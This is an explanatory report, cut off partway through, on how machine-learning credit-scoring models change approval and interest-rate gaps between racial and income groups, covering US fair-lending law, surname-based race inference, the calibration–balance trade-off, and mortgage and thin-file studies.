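# Machine-learning credit scoring and unequal outcomes across borrower groups

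## How credit scores work and how gaps between groups are measured

Credit scoring uses statistics to predict whether a person will repay a loan. In the United States, three private companies called credit bureaus collect records of most consumer borrowing, and scoring firms turn those records into a number that lenders consult before approving a credit card, car loan or mortgage. According to Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024), the Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first such score in 1958 and its widely used FICO score in 1989. The paper also cites an estimate that 11% of consumers have no score, with the unscored concentrated among young, low-income and minority people.

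Lenders increasingly make the same prediction with machine-learning models, which find patterns in past loans without a person specifying them beforehand. Under a new model, some applicants look safer than they did under the old score and others look riskier. If these two groups differ by race or income, switching models changes who can borrow and what they pay. Researchers disagree about the direction of that effect in American lending, partly because they measure different things.

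### From credit file to loan offer

When a person applies to an online lender for a $10,000 loan, the lender first pulls their credit file, which lists their loans and cards, balances, available credit, monthly payments, recent credit applications and any late payments. Some applicants have a thin file, meaning few accounts or a short history, so the lender has little information about them.

A model uses the applicant's credit file to estimate the probability that they will default. Albanesi and Vamossy define default as the outcome that commercial scores are designed to predict, a payment 90 or more days late on any debt within the next eight quarters. In their national sample, 18.4% of people met this definition.

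The next steps vary by lender. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the law firm Relman Colfax, describes the process at Upstart, an online platform that assesses applicants for partner banks. Upstart and two advocacy groups appointed the firm as an independent monitor. An applicant must first meet the minimum requirements of at least one bank, such as a verifiable identity and a minimum credit score. Upstart's model then predicts the chances of default and of early repayment. A pricing program converts those predictions into an annual interest rate, and a final program compares that rate with the highest rate each bank allows. If the rate is above every eligible bank's limit, Upstart declines the applicant.

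Suppose a lender pays 5% a year for its money, makes one-year loans, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. To break even, it needs (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05, where p is the default probability and r is the interest rate. The break-even rate is about 15% when p is 9% and about 28% when p is 18%. If the lender charges at most 25%, it makes an offer to the applicant with a 9% default probability and refuses the one with 18%. Real lenders recover part of what defaulters owe and add a profit margin, so their figures differ, but under this design they still refuse applicants whose rate would exceed the ceiling. The same overestimate of risk can therefore raise one applicant's rate by a few percentage points and lead the lender to refuse another.

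### Scorecards and flexible models

A logistic scorecard is the traditional way to turn a credit file into a probability of default. Each fact in the file adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and a standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z into a probability. Suppose an applicant starts at −3.0, gains 1.2 for card balances close to the limit, gains 0.8 for a recent missed payment and loses 0.5 for a ten-year credit history. The total is −1.5, which gives a default probability of about 18%. Without the missed payment, the total would be −2.3 and the probability about 9%.

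Scoring firms keep their formulas secret but publish the broad factors behind a score. Albanesi and Vamossy report the advertised weights as about 35% of the variation in scores for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types.

A scorecard this simple can't adjust the weight of one fact according to the others. In the example, the missed payment adds 0.8 whether the borrower has one card or twelve, two years of history or twenty. A modeler can divide a variable into bands with separate points, or add a term for a combination of facts, but has to identify those bands and combinations in advance.

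Models built from decision trees find such patterns on their own. A tree sorts past borrowers by a series of splits (are card balances above 80% of the limit? if so, is the history shorter than two years?) and assigns each final group the default rate of its borrowers. One tree is crude, so modelers combine hundreds. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the data. Boosting adds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting models are flexible enough to fit curves, where risk stays flat up to some level of debt and then climbs, and interactions, where a missed payment matters more in a short history than in a long one.

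Flexible models can also handle many more variables. Albanesi and Vamossy combined boosted trees with a neural network, another kind of flexible model, and used 79 variables from the credit files of a panel of one million households. They trained the model on one quarter's data and tested it on data from eight quarters later, so the training data did not include the outcomes it had to predict. They used only the kind of information that ordinary scores already use, so they were comparing methods rather than data. Some lenders also add alternative data, meaning facts from outside the traditional credit file, such as bank transactions, rent payments or schooling. Upstart changed both the method and the data. When a study finds that a new model helps or hurts a group, it therefore matters whether the lender changed the method, the data or both.

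Analysts usually grade such models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the model orders borrowers, so halving every predicted default probability would leave it unchanged, even though a lender using those predictions would set nearly every interest rate too low.

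### What US law keeps out of the model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress first passed in 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate in any part of a credit transaction on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer-credit law. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act adds disability and the presence of children in the household.

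Age is a partial exception, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use an applicant's age as long as it does not count against the elderly. Commercial credit scores still leave out age, along with location, salary and occupation, according to Albanesi and Vamossy. Income is not a protected trait, so a gap between richer and poorer applicants raises a legal question only where it overlaps with a gap by race or another protected trait.

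Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, is the use of a protected trait, or a close proxy for it, in a decision. A lender that puts race into its model commits disparate treatment even if it means well. A proxy is a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. Relman Colfax gives as likely examples small-area location, because American neighborhoods are so segregated, and language preference, because it tracks national origin so closely. Courts and agencies have never settled how close a proxy must be for its use to count as disparate treatment. Flexible models make the limit harder to enforce, because a model may recover race from a combination of permitted variables, none of which would reveal it alone. This report calls that recovery triangulation.

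Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face. The test has three steps:

1. Does the practice put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need? Predicting who will repay is the standard example in lending.
3. If it does, could another practice serve the same need with less harm to the group? Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, and a lender that passes one over fails the test.

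The test is still a way to think about models, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) has since issued a final rule changing the disparate-impact provisions under the credit act.

A model that passes a test for disparate treatment can still fail one for disparate impact. Even if it contains no proxy for group membership, it may reject far more applicants from one group because an ordinary credit variable, such as length of credit history, differs between groups.

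### Inferring race when lenders do not record it

Measuring a racial gap requires knowing each applicant's race, but American lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. Regulators, lenders and researchers estimate it instead, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure. The analyst starts with the applicant's surname. In the census list, 73% of people named Smith report being non-Hispanic White, so an applicant named Smith starts with a 73% probability of being non-Hispanic White. The analyst then finds the applicant's address on a census map and adjusts the probability based on the racial and ethnic makeup of the area.

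The adjustment follows Bayes' rule. For each group, it multiplies the surname probability by the share of that group's national population living in the applicant's neighborhood, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 70% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black, and the neighborhood is home to one in 100,000 of the country's White adults and five in 100,000 of its Black adults. The products are in the ratio 0.7 to 1.5, so the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 30% to 68%.

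The rule assumes that once race is known, surname and location carry no further information about each other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes an extension that adds first names and makes the same assumption about them.

The CFPB checked the BISG estimates against 190,435 mortgage applications on which people had reported their race. For Black applicants the AUC was 0.95, meaning that if one Black applicant and one applicant from another group were chosen at random, the Black applicant would have the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. Surname alone gave 0.87 and location alone 0.90. The method did poorly for American Indian and multiracial applicants, with an AUC of about 0.68 for each. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also found that BISG was the best of several methods on mortgage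 data.

An analyst can use these probabilities in two ways. The proportional method counts a person with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White as half a person in each group. The cut-off method counts anyone above a threshold, such as 80%, as a full member of a group and everyone else as a non-member. The cut-off method misses some members. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, 11,073 applicants had reported being Hispanic, but the cut-off yielded 8,314, while adding up the probabilities gave 11,516. The proportional method can also distort a gap between groups. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites small-business loan data in which BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points and an image-based estimate of race gave 2.3.

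BISG also needs a national table of surnames by race, which few countries have. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), this is why BISG is used mostly in the United States.

### Approval gaps and price gaps

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The approval gap is 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the comparison group's, is 45/60, or 0.75.

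Relman Colfax considered a search for a better model justified when the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb from employment law. The significance requirement rules out few gaps in a big lender's data, where even a trivial difference will pass the test.

The adverse impact ratio can make a gap look small when a lender approves most applicants. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, yet the lender refuses members of the second group five times as often. Because the gap looks small in approvals but large in refusals, it helps to have the underlying rates.

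The price gap is the difference in interest rates between groups of approved borrowers. Because rates vary along a scale, analysts often express the gap as a standardized mean difference. They divide the difference between the two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, which measures how widely rates vary across all applicants. If Black borrowers pay 21% on average, White borrowers pay 19% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the standardized mean difference is 0.25. Relman Colfax set its threshold for concern at 0.30. Analysts can apply the same measure to default probabilities before the lender sets a price.

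Approval and price gaps can move in opposite directions. If a lender starts offering expensive loans to people it used to refuse, and many of them are Black, its approval gap will narrow. But the average rate its Black borrowers pay will rise, widening the price gap even though nobody's offer has got worse.

The measured gap also depends on which applicants are compared. Relman Colfax compared all applicants in one group with all applicants in the other, without adjusting for credit history. An economist looking for bias in a loan officer's judgment would more likely compare applicants with similar files. Adjusting in this way can hide the gap when the lender uses an automated model. If the score produces the gap, comparing only people with equal scores makes it disappear. But the unadjusted figure mixes any fault in the model with real differences in the risk of default.

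### When calibration and balance conflict

Two further measures compare the accuracy of scores across groups. Calibration means that people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their group. Balance means that people with the same repayment outcome received similar scores, whatever their group. In most real lending, no model can satisfy both, even though each seems like a minimum requirement for a fair model.

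In a hypothetical example, a model sorts people from two groups of 100 into a low-risk band, where 10% default, and a high-risk band, where 50% do.

| Group | Band | People | Default | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low risk (10%) | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| A | High risk (50%) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Low risk (10%) | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| B | High risk (50%) | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The model is calibrated. Borrowers in the high-risk band have a 50% chance of default in either group, so a lender who charges them all the same rate is pricing the risk correctly. But among borrowers who repay, 10 of 82 in group A (about 12%) are in the high-risk band, compared with 30 of 66 in group B (about 45%). A reliable borrower from group B is therefore nearly four times as likely as one from group A to pay the high rate or go without a loan.

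To bring group B's figure down to 12% by moving people between bands, the lender would have to shift about 22 of the 30 repayers into the low-risk band. Because it cannot tell them apart from the defaulters in the same band, it would have to move about 44 people, 22 of whom would default. Group B's low-risk band would then hold 84 people with 26 defaults, a rate of 31%, against 10% for group A, so the label would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The lender would also have used group membership to set scores, which is disparate treatment when the group is defined by a protected trait.

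Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same overall rate of the predicted outcome. In lending, where that outcome is default, the conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' defaulters, and equal average scores for their non-defaulters.

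Algebra shows why a score generally cannot be both calibrated and balanced when two groups have different default rates. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its non-defaulters and y the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example, the default rates are 18% and 34%, and the average score of non-defaulters is about 15% in group A and 28% in group B.

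The theorem holds whether the scores come from a scorecard, a flexible model or human judgment, and even if the model leaves out race. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' default rates are nearly equal. They did not say which condition to give up. Their example was a dispute over a tool that predicts reoffending. Critics had shown that the tool violated balance, and its defenders had shown that it was calibrated.

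The same can happen in lending. A bank can correctly show that its scores are calibrated for both Black and White borrowers, but this does not resolve a complaint that, among borrowers who repay, Black borrowers pay more than White borrowers. A more accurate model can ease the conflict, because x moves toward 0 and y toward 1 as prediction improves. That helps group B only if predictions become more accurate for group B.

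## The case that more flexible models widen gaps

The main evidence that machine learning widens racial gaps in lending comes from the US mortgage market. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on the same loans with traditional and machine-learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, although neither kind of model used race. They also show mathematically that a better model must make some borrowers look riskier, and they use data to identify those borrowers.

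### Why a better model makes some borrowers look riskier

Suppose a lender wants the predictions with the smallest average squared error. It switches from a method limited to a narrow class of formulas, such as straight lines, to one that allows all of those formulas and many others. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in slides with the same title as the paper, state a lemma that the best predictions under the new method are a mean-preserving spread of the best predictions under the old one. This means that the new predictions have the same average but are more spread out.

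Each borrower's new prediction equals the old prediction plus a revision, u. The best predictions under either method must match the actual default rate on average, because otherwise the lender could reduce its errors by shifting every prediction up or down. So u averages zero, and unless the two methods agree about every borrower, some borrowers' estimated risk goes up and others' goes down. The revision is also uncorrelated with the old predictions, because otherwise the lender could have improved those by widening or narrowing their spread. The variance of the new predictions is therefore the variance of the old ones plus the variance of u.

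The proof holds exactly for classes of formulas that a lender can add together and rescale. Logistic scorecards and random forests meet that condition only approximately, but the basic point still holds as long as both models correctly predict the average default rate.

The losers can come mostly from one group, as a small example shows. Let x be the change in an applicant's income over the past year, on a scale where zero is typical, and let the true default risk be 2% + 2% × x², so that risk is higher after a sharp fall or a sharp rise. Groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A has an x of 0.5 and half has −0.5, so everyone in it has a true risk of 2.5%. Half of group B has an x of 1.5 and half has −1.5, so everyone in it has a true risk of 6.5%.

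A straight line can't follow a U-shaped curve. If it slopes upward, it fits the right side of the U better and the left side worse, so the best-fitting line is flat and predicts the overall average default rate of 4.5% for everyone. A flexible model fits the curve and predicts 2.5% for group A and 6.5% for group B. If the lender pays 5% for its money and recovers nothing from defaulters, its break-even interest rate is about 9.9% for everyone under the straight line, compared with 7.7% for group A and 12.3% for group B under the flexible model.

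The two groups have the same average x. Group B loses because its members lie further from the middle, where the straight line understated the risk. If the curve bent the other way, with a risk of 7% − 2% × x², the flexible model would cut group B's predicted risk to 2.5% and raise group A's to 6.5%. So the lemma guarantees that there will be losers, but who they are depends on the shape of the true risk curve and on where each group lies along it.

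Group B may not have been wronged, since its new price matches its default rate and group A was covering part of its losses under the old model. But this defense takes the difference in x as given. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021) notes in the lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* that a prediction model treats its inputs as determined outside the model, so an argument about a fair algorithm soon becomes an argument about a fair society. If group B's incomes vary more because employers treat its members worse, an accurate model will give them a higher interest rate as a result of that treatment.

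### Flexibility and triangulation

The same predictions can arise when x has no effect on repayment. Suppose every member of group A has a default risk of 2.5% and every member of group B a risk of 6.5%, whatever happened to their income. The values of x are as before. A straight line still predicts 4.5% for everyone, because x is as likely to be positive as negative in both groups and therefore has no linear relation to group membership. A flexible model again predicts 2.5% and 6.5%, but x is now useful only because it identifies who belongs to group B.

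Fuster and colleagues write the two possibilities as equations. Under flexibility, y = P(x) + ε, where y is default, x is a borrower characteristic, P is a curve and ε is chance. This equation does not include group membership. Under triangulation, y = βx + γg + ε, where g is group membership and the relation between x and default is a straight line.

In the example, no amount of data on x and repayment could show whether income swings matter or only group membership does. An analyst would need some members of group A with an x of 1.5. Their risk would be 6.5% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. Real groups overlap, so researchers can partly answer the question.

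Whether the ban on proxies would prevent the wider gap depends on why a variable predicts default. If the variable does so only by revealing race, the ban covers it, and removing it would also remove its effect on the gap. If it predicts default in its own right, the ban leaves the wider gap in place, and the legal dispute is then about disparate impact.

### Who gained in the mortgage data

The researchers linked two sources. Records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act give each applicant's income, race, ethnicity and sex, so the researchers did not have to infer race from names and addresses. Data from the firm Black Knight give the credit score, interest rate and payment record. The linked data cover 9.4 million mortgages of under $1 million from 2009 to 2013. Lenders had either kept these loans or sold them to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies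 that buy mortgages. The researchers counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 or more days behind within three years. Fewer than 1% of the loans defaulted.

The simplest of the three models was a logistic scorecard in which risk rose or fell steadily with income, FICO score and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). A better scorecard split these variables into bands, such as 20 FICO points or $25,000 of income. The flexible model was a random forest, which the researchers then recalibrated so that its predicted default rates matched the observed ones. All three models also used a dozen other facts, including the loan's size, term and purpose, the state, and the difference between the loan's interest rate and the market average at the time.

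The researchers fitted the models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The forest's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, was 14.3% higher than the banded scorecard's. Its precision, the share of predicted defaults that actually occurred, was 5.1% higher. Boosted trees did about as well as the forest.

The improvement was slight in absolute terms. In an appendix to the 2020 slides, AUC rises from 0.857 to 0.863 and R² from 0.028 to 0.032. But small gains in accuracy can come with large changes for individuals. In one illustration, the researchers varied only income and FICO score. Their contour lines for default risk ran from 0.1% to 0.5% for the banded scorecard and from 0.2% to 1.3% for the forest.

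The random forest rated about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers as safer than the scorecard did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers reported these shares in an article for the economics site VoxEU, and the Stone Centre's later summary, *Predictably unequal?*, repeats them. They reached the same conclusion when they reran the comparison without FICO scores, without interest rates, and on loans from 2009 to 2011 alone.

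Half of Black and Hispanic borrowers gained, so the forest separated people within each group as well as between groups. These shares don't show how much each borrower's estimated risk changed. Most borrowers overall looked safer, but the average prediction should barely have moved, so the increases in estimated risk were typically bigger than the decreases.

### How much of the gain came from race

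The forest could triangulate to some extent. When the researchers trained it to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic from the same variables, it reached an AUC of about 0.75 in the 2020 slides. But the scorecards also reached about 0.75, and the forest did better mainly on other measures, such as precision.

If the forest predicts default better mainly because it recovers race from other variables, a scorecard that includes race should capture most of the same improvement. To test this, the researchers added race to the scorecard, then let the effects of other variables differ by race, and then switched to a forest. They also ran the steps in the opposite order, switching to a forest first and adding race last. The table shows the share of the total accuracy gain that came from each source.

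| Accuracy measure | Race added first: race | Race added first: flexibility | Forest first: flexibility | Forest first: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 8% | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | 31% | 69% | 94% | 6% |
| R² | 8% | 92% | 93% | 7% |

Flexibility accounts for at least 90% of the gain in AUC and R², whether it is added before or after race. For precision, its share falls to 69% when race is added first, mostly because letting other variables' effects differ by race accounts for 22% of the gain by itself. Race and flexibility evidently provide some of the same improvement in precision, and that shared part is attributed to whichever is added first.

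*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) provides support from a different kind of test. It fitted separate default models for each group, which allows unrestricted use of group membership, and found that accuracy changed little. Separate models brought no gain in precision for a 35-variable logistic model either, and the group-specific models relied on similar variables in similar ways. These two results count against the explanation that the pooled machine-learning models had already reconstructed group membership from the other data. Race seems to add little information about default once a model has the rest of the file, so triangulation would add little to its predictions.

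Still, the table shows the sources of the gain in accuracy, which may differ from the sources of the gap between groups. Suppose a new model revises borrowers' estimated risk by a typical 1 percentage point, up or down, and the average revision is +0.25 points in one group and −0.25 in another of equal size. The gain in accuracy is the average squared revision, which is 1. The difference between the groups contributes 0.25 squared, or about 6% of that gain. This difference could come wholly from triangulation, and the accuracy table would look much the same. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider disparity in interest rates primarily to flexibility, and the decomposition is consistent with that, but triangulation's small share of the accuracy gain doesn't rule out a large share of the gap.

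In their VoxEU article, the researchers say the unequal effects involve no unlawful discrimination because none of the models uses race as an input. Excluding race answers a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact.

### Approvals and prices move apart

Estimated risk is not yet a loan offer. To get from one to the other, Fuster and colleagues modeled lenders that compete until each loan only breaks even. The value to a lender of lending an amount L at interest rate R is

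NPV = [(1 − P)(1 + R)L + P × L̃] / (1 + ρ) − L

where P is the probability of default, L̃ is what the lender recovers after a default, and ρ is its cost of funds. Competition pushes R down until this value is zero. P rises with R, because a bigger payment is harder to keep up, so for some borrowers no rate is high enough to break even. The lender refuses them.

Collateral keeps the differences in price small. The researchers assumed that after a default a lender recovers the lesser of the debt and three-quarters of the home's value, minus costs of 10% of the loan. On a $200,000 loan against a $250,000 home, the lender would recover $167,500. If funds cost 4%, the break-even interest rate is about 5.1% when the default probability is 5% and about 6.3% when it is 10%. If the lender recovered nothing, the two rates would be 9.5% and 15.6%.

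The model also requires an estimate of how much a higher interest rate raises the risk of default. Ordinary loan data exaggerate this effect because lenders charge more to people who already look risky, so high rates and defaults go together even when the rate didn't cause the default. The researchers restricted this estimate to fully documented loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought, where lenders had less room to act on private impressions of a borrower. They then scaled down the estimated effect, which was about 1.7 times the causal effect implied by Fuster and Willen's earlier work.

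The next table gives the simulated results from the 2020 slides, which Goldsmith-Pinkham presented unchanged in April 2021. Rates are in percentage points above or below the market average.

| Group | Approved: scorecard → forest | Average rate: scorecard → forest | Standard deviation of rates: scorecard → forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% → 79.3% | +0.022 → +0.060 | 0.365 → 0.461 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% → 86.4% | −0.031 → −0.008 | 0.333 → 0.414 |
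| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% → 91.1% | −0.083 → −0.090 | 0.296 → 0.356 |
| Asian | 92.4% → 93.3% | −0.108 → −0.123 | 0.274 → 0.322 |

Approvals rise for every group. They rise most for Black borrowers, whose approval gap with White non-Hispanic borrowers narrows modestly, from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, while their adverse impact ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.87. The gap for Hispanic borrowers stays at 4.7 points. The researchers describe machine learning as a benefit to disadvantaged groups at the approval stage, but the benefit is mainly greater access to loans rather than a smaller gap.

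The gap in mortgage rates between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers, however, widens from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, an increase of more than 40%, and the Hispanic gap widens from 0.052 to 0.082. On a $200,000 mortgage, the Black–White gap grows from about $210 to about $300 a year. That is not much money for one household, but it is noticeable relative to the small variation in mortgage rates. Divided by the standard deviation of White borrowers' rates, the gap rises from about 0.35 to 0.42. The monitors at Relman Colfax treated anything above 0.30 as a cause for concern.

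Part of the change in average rates comes from a change in who gets a loan. In the slides, Black and Hispanic borrowers whom only the forest approves pay one percentage point above the market average, which raises the group's average. Among those whom both models approve, the average barely changes, from −0.04 to −0.03. Much of the increase in the table therefore seems to come from wider access to loans.

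The gap also widens among borrowers whom both models approve, from about 0.06 to 0.09 points, so newly approved borrowers don't explain all of the increase. It widens mainly because the average rate for White and Asian borrowers in this group falls from −0.10 to −0.12, while the rate for Black and Hispanic borrowers does not fall.

The spread of rates also grows within every group, and it grows most among Black borrowers. Two Black borrowers who would have paid nearly the same rate under the scorecard are more likely to pay different rates under the forest. Some Black borrowers pay much lower rates under the forest, which a comparison of group averages doesn't show.

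### What the mortgage simulation leaves out

The data cover only people who obtained a mortgage, not those whom lenders turned down between 2009 and 2013, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Real lenders had approved all the Black borrowers in the data, but the simulated scorecard approves only 77.7% of them, so its refusals differ from those lenders actually made. If lenders were refusing reliable Black applicants in those years, a flexible model might have identified some of them, and the study would miss that benefit. It would also miss any harm to applicants whom a flexible model would have ranked even lower. This problem affects the price results less than the approval results, because the price results concern people who did borrow.

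The period also matters, because lenders were cautious after the financial crisis and few of their loans defaulted. A random forest learns its risk curves from defaults, so it had few examples to learn from among the riskiest borrowers, where the simulated refusals also occur. The curves may have looked different in 2006, and there is no strong reason to expect them to hold for credit cards or personal loans, where lenders can't recover losses by selling a house.

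The lenders in the study are hypothetical as well. Each prices every loan to break even, so a borrower whose estimated risk falls gets a lower rate. A lender with less competition could keep the savings on borrowers who now look safer and still charge more to those who look riskier. Everyone's rates would then be higher than in the simulation, and the gap could be larger or smaller depending on which borrowers shop around.

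None of this affects the lemma, but it does mean that the estimates describe only one change of method in one unusually safe set of mortgages. The sizes of the approval and price effects are therefore less certain than the finding that better prediction left a larger share of borrowers worse off in some groups than in others.

### Later tests in Europe and the United States

The closest later test found no widening. Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, simulated a switch from a logistic model to combinations of machine-learning models on the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers. The new models were more accurate overall. Accuracy and error rates differed between groups defined by race, gender, health and deprivation under both the old and new models, and the switch made these differences neither worse nor better.

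Bono and colleagues, who worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, asked whether the models made more mistakes about some groups than others, but did not estimate interest rates. Their finding therefore contradicts the American result less directly than it seems to. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still raise the average price for one of them, as the flexible model does in the example of groups A and B, where it gets both groups exactly right.

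*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) found a wider approval gap with a neural network than with a logistic model at a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study used 20,000 applications, of which 15.2% ended in default within a year. The logistic model reached an AUC of 0.734, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group. The neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 and lowered the ratio to 0.58. Both models used the same application data, so the method appears to account for the change.

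The approval result is the opposite of the one for Black mortgage borrowers in the United States, and the two lenders have little in common. The European lender's default rate was about twenty times as high, and its loans were not secured by homes. The ratio for the European lender is also uncertain, because the study inferred group membership from surnames and clusters of postcodes and tested the models on a fifth of the applications, or about 4,000.

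How a lender uses a flexible model can matter as much as the model. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and colleagues (2022) found that a lender could reduce disparities between low- and moderate-income neighborhoods and other neighborhoods by setting a separate approval cut-off for each group. However, more people who went on to default were then classed as good risks. More sophisticated models improved this trade-off, so the extra accuracy that widens a gap under a single cut-off could instead help narrow it under separate cut-offs.

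The studies also differ in the data their models used. The forest in the mortgage study had only the FICO score to represent a borrower's whole credit history. It could treat a score of 650 differently at low and high incomes, but it could not distinguish a 650 that reflects missed payments from one that reflects a short record, so it could not correct errors in the score. Albanesi and Vamossy gave their model 79 variables from the credit file itself and found that young, low-income and minority borrowers gained. But more variables do not guarantee that outcome. The Southern European models had 38, including app log-ins and psychometric test results, and the gap still widened.

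## The case that thin credit files, not models, are the problem

The random forest in the mortgage study used a ready-made FICO score, so it inherited any errors in that score. In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measure errors of this kind. They argue that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants mainly because of what their credit files contain, and that better modeling therefore cannot remove the difference. The evidence for this difference in accuracy is strong. Its cause is less settled, because a file can be uninformative when it holds too little or when it records past defaults, and the two problems have different remedies.

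### Reading the risk of people who got no mortgage

Blattner and Nelson linked credit files from the credit bureau TransUnion to a marketing database and property records. The half-yearly files cover about 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 and include their VantageScore 3.0, a competitor to the FICO score. The researchers inferred race from the names and address histories in the marketing database, using a version of BISG. The property records supplied the mortgages and lenders. The minority group combines all racial and ethnic minorities, and the low-income group is the bottom quarter of applicants by TransUnion's estimate of income.

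The files do not record refusals directly, so Blattner and Nelson counted a refusal whenever a mortgage lender checked someone's credit and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This method also counts people who changed their minds or lost the house to another buyer, so the approval rates are rough.

Most refused applicants (91%) had other debts, and their repayment of those debts gives an indirect view of how they would have handled a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore counted applicants as defaulting if they fell 90 or more days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. Among applicants with any credit account, 36% of those refused fell at least 90 days behind on one, compared with 10% of those approved.

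The method can be checked on approved applicants, because their mortgage records are visible too. Of those who defaulted on another loan, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. The link is strong but far from complete, because about two-thirds of those who fell behind on the mortgage had not defaulted on another loan. For comparing minority and non-minority borrowers, it matters more that the measure works about equally well for both groups.

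### How much less accurate the scores are

VantageScore has an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower. Its AUC is 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, which is 9% lower. These gaps look small partly because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's improvement over guessing is about 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

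Blattner and Nelson also grouped applicants by score and calculated how closely the groups' default rates followed their scores. The R² was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants.

The racial gap persists when card and car-loan defaults no longer stand in for mortgage defaults. When Blattner and Nelson reconstructed mortgage defaults for the refused applicants, the AUC was lower for everyone but still differed by race, at 0.75 and 0.70. The gap was only 0.025 among approved borrowers whose race came from their own mortgage applications. We would expect some narrowing in that group, because lenders have already rejected many of the applicants whom the score ranks badly.

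A less accurate score also separates good risks from bad ones less sharply. An extra 50 points is associated with about 53% lower odds of default among non-minority applicants, but only about 39% lower odds among minority applicants. The same score may therefore correspond to different default risks in the two groups. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise can produce this pattern without any bias in the score. However, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, trace racial gaps in scores mainly to differences in missed payments.

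### Three kinds of error

A score can go wrong because of the model, because of the data, or because the future is hard to predict. Let θ be an applicant's true default probability and f(X) the prediction that a single model, fitted to everyone, makes from the existing credit file X. Blattner and Nelson split the error by inserting intermediate predictions:

f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f_g(X̃)] + [f_g(X̃) − f̄_g(X̄)] + [f̄_g(X̄) − θ]

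Here f_g is a model fitted only to the applicant's own group, X̃ is a fuller version of the credit file, and f̄_g is a model that uses X̄, all the data that could help. The intermediate terms between f(X) and θ cancel, so the bracketed terms always add up to the total error.

A hypothetical applicant has a true default probability of 5%. The ordinary model predicts 12%, and a model fitted to the applicant's group predicts 11%. With a longer credit history the prediction would be 7%, and with the ideal data it would be 6%.

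- **Approximation error** is 1 point, from 12% to 11%. The single model has missed a pattern that is particular to the group, perhaps because the law keeps group membership out of the model or because the group is a small part of the training data.
- **Data error** is 5 points, from 11% to 6%. Of these, 4 points come from the short credit history and 1 point from facts that credit files leave out altogether.
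- **Irreducible error** is the last point, from 6% to 5%. Not even the ideal data would have removed it.

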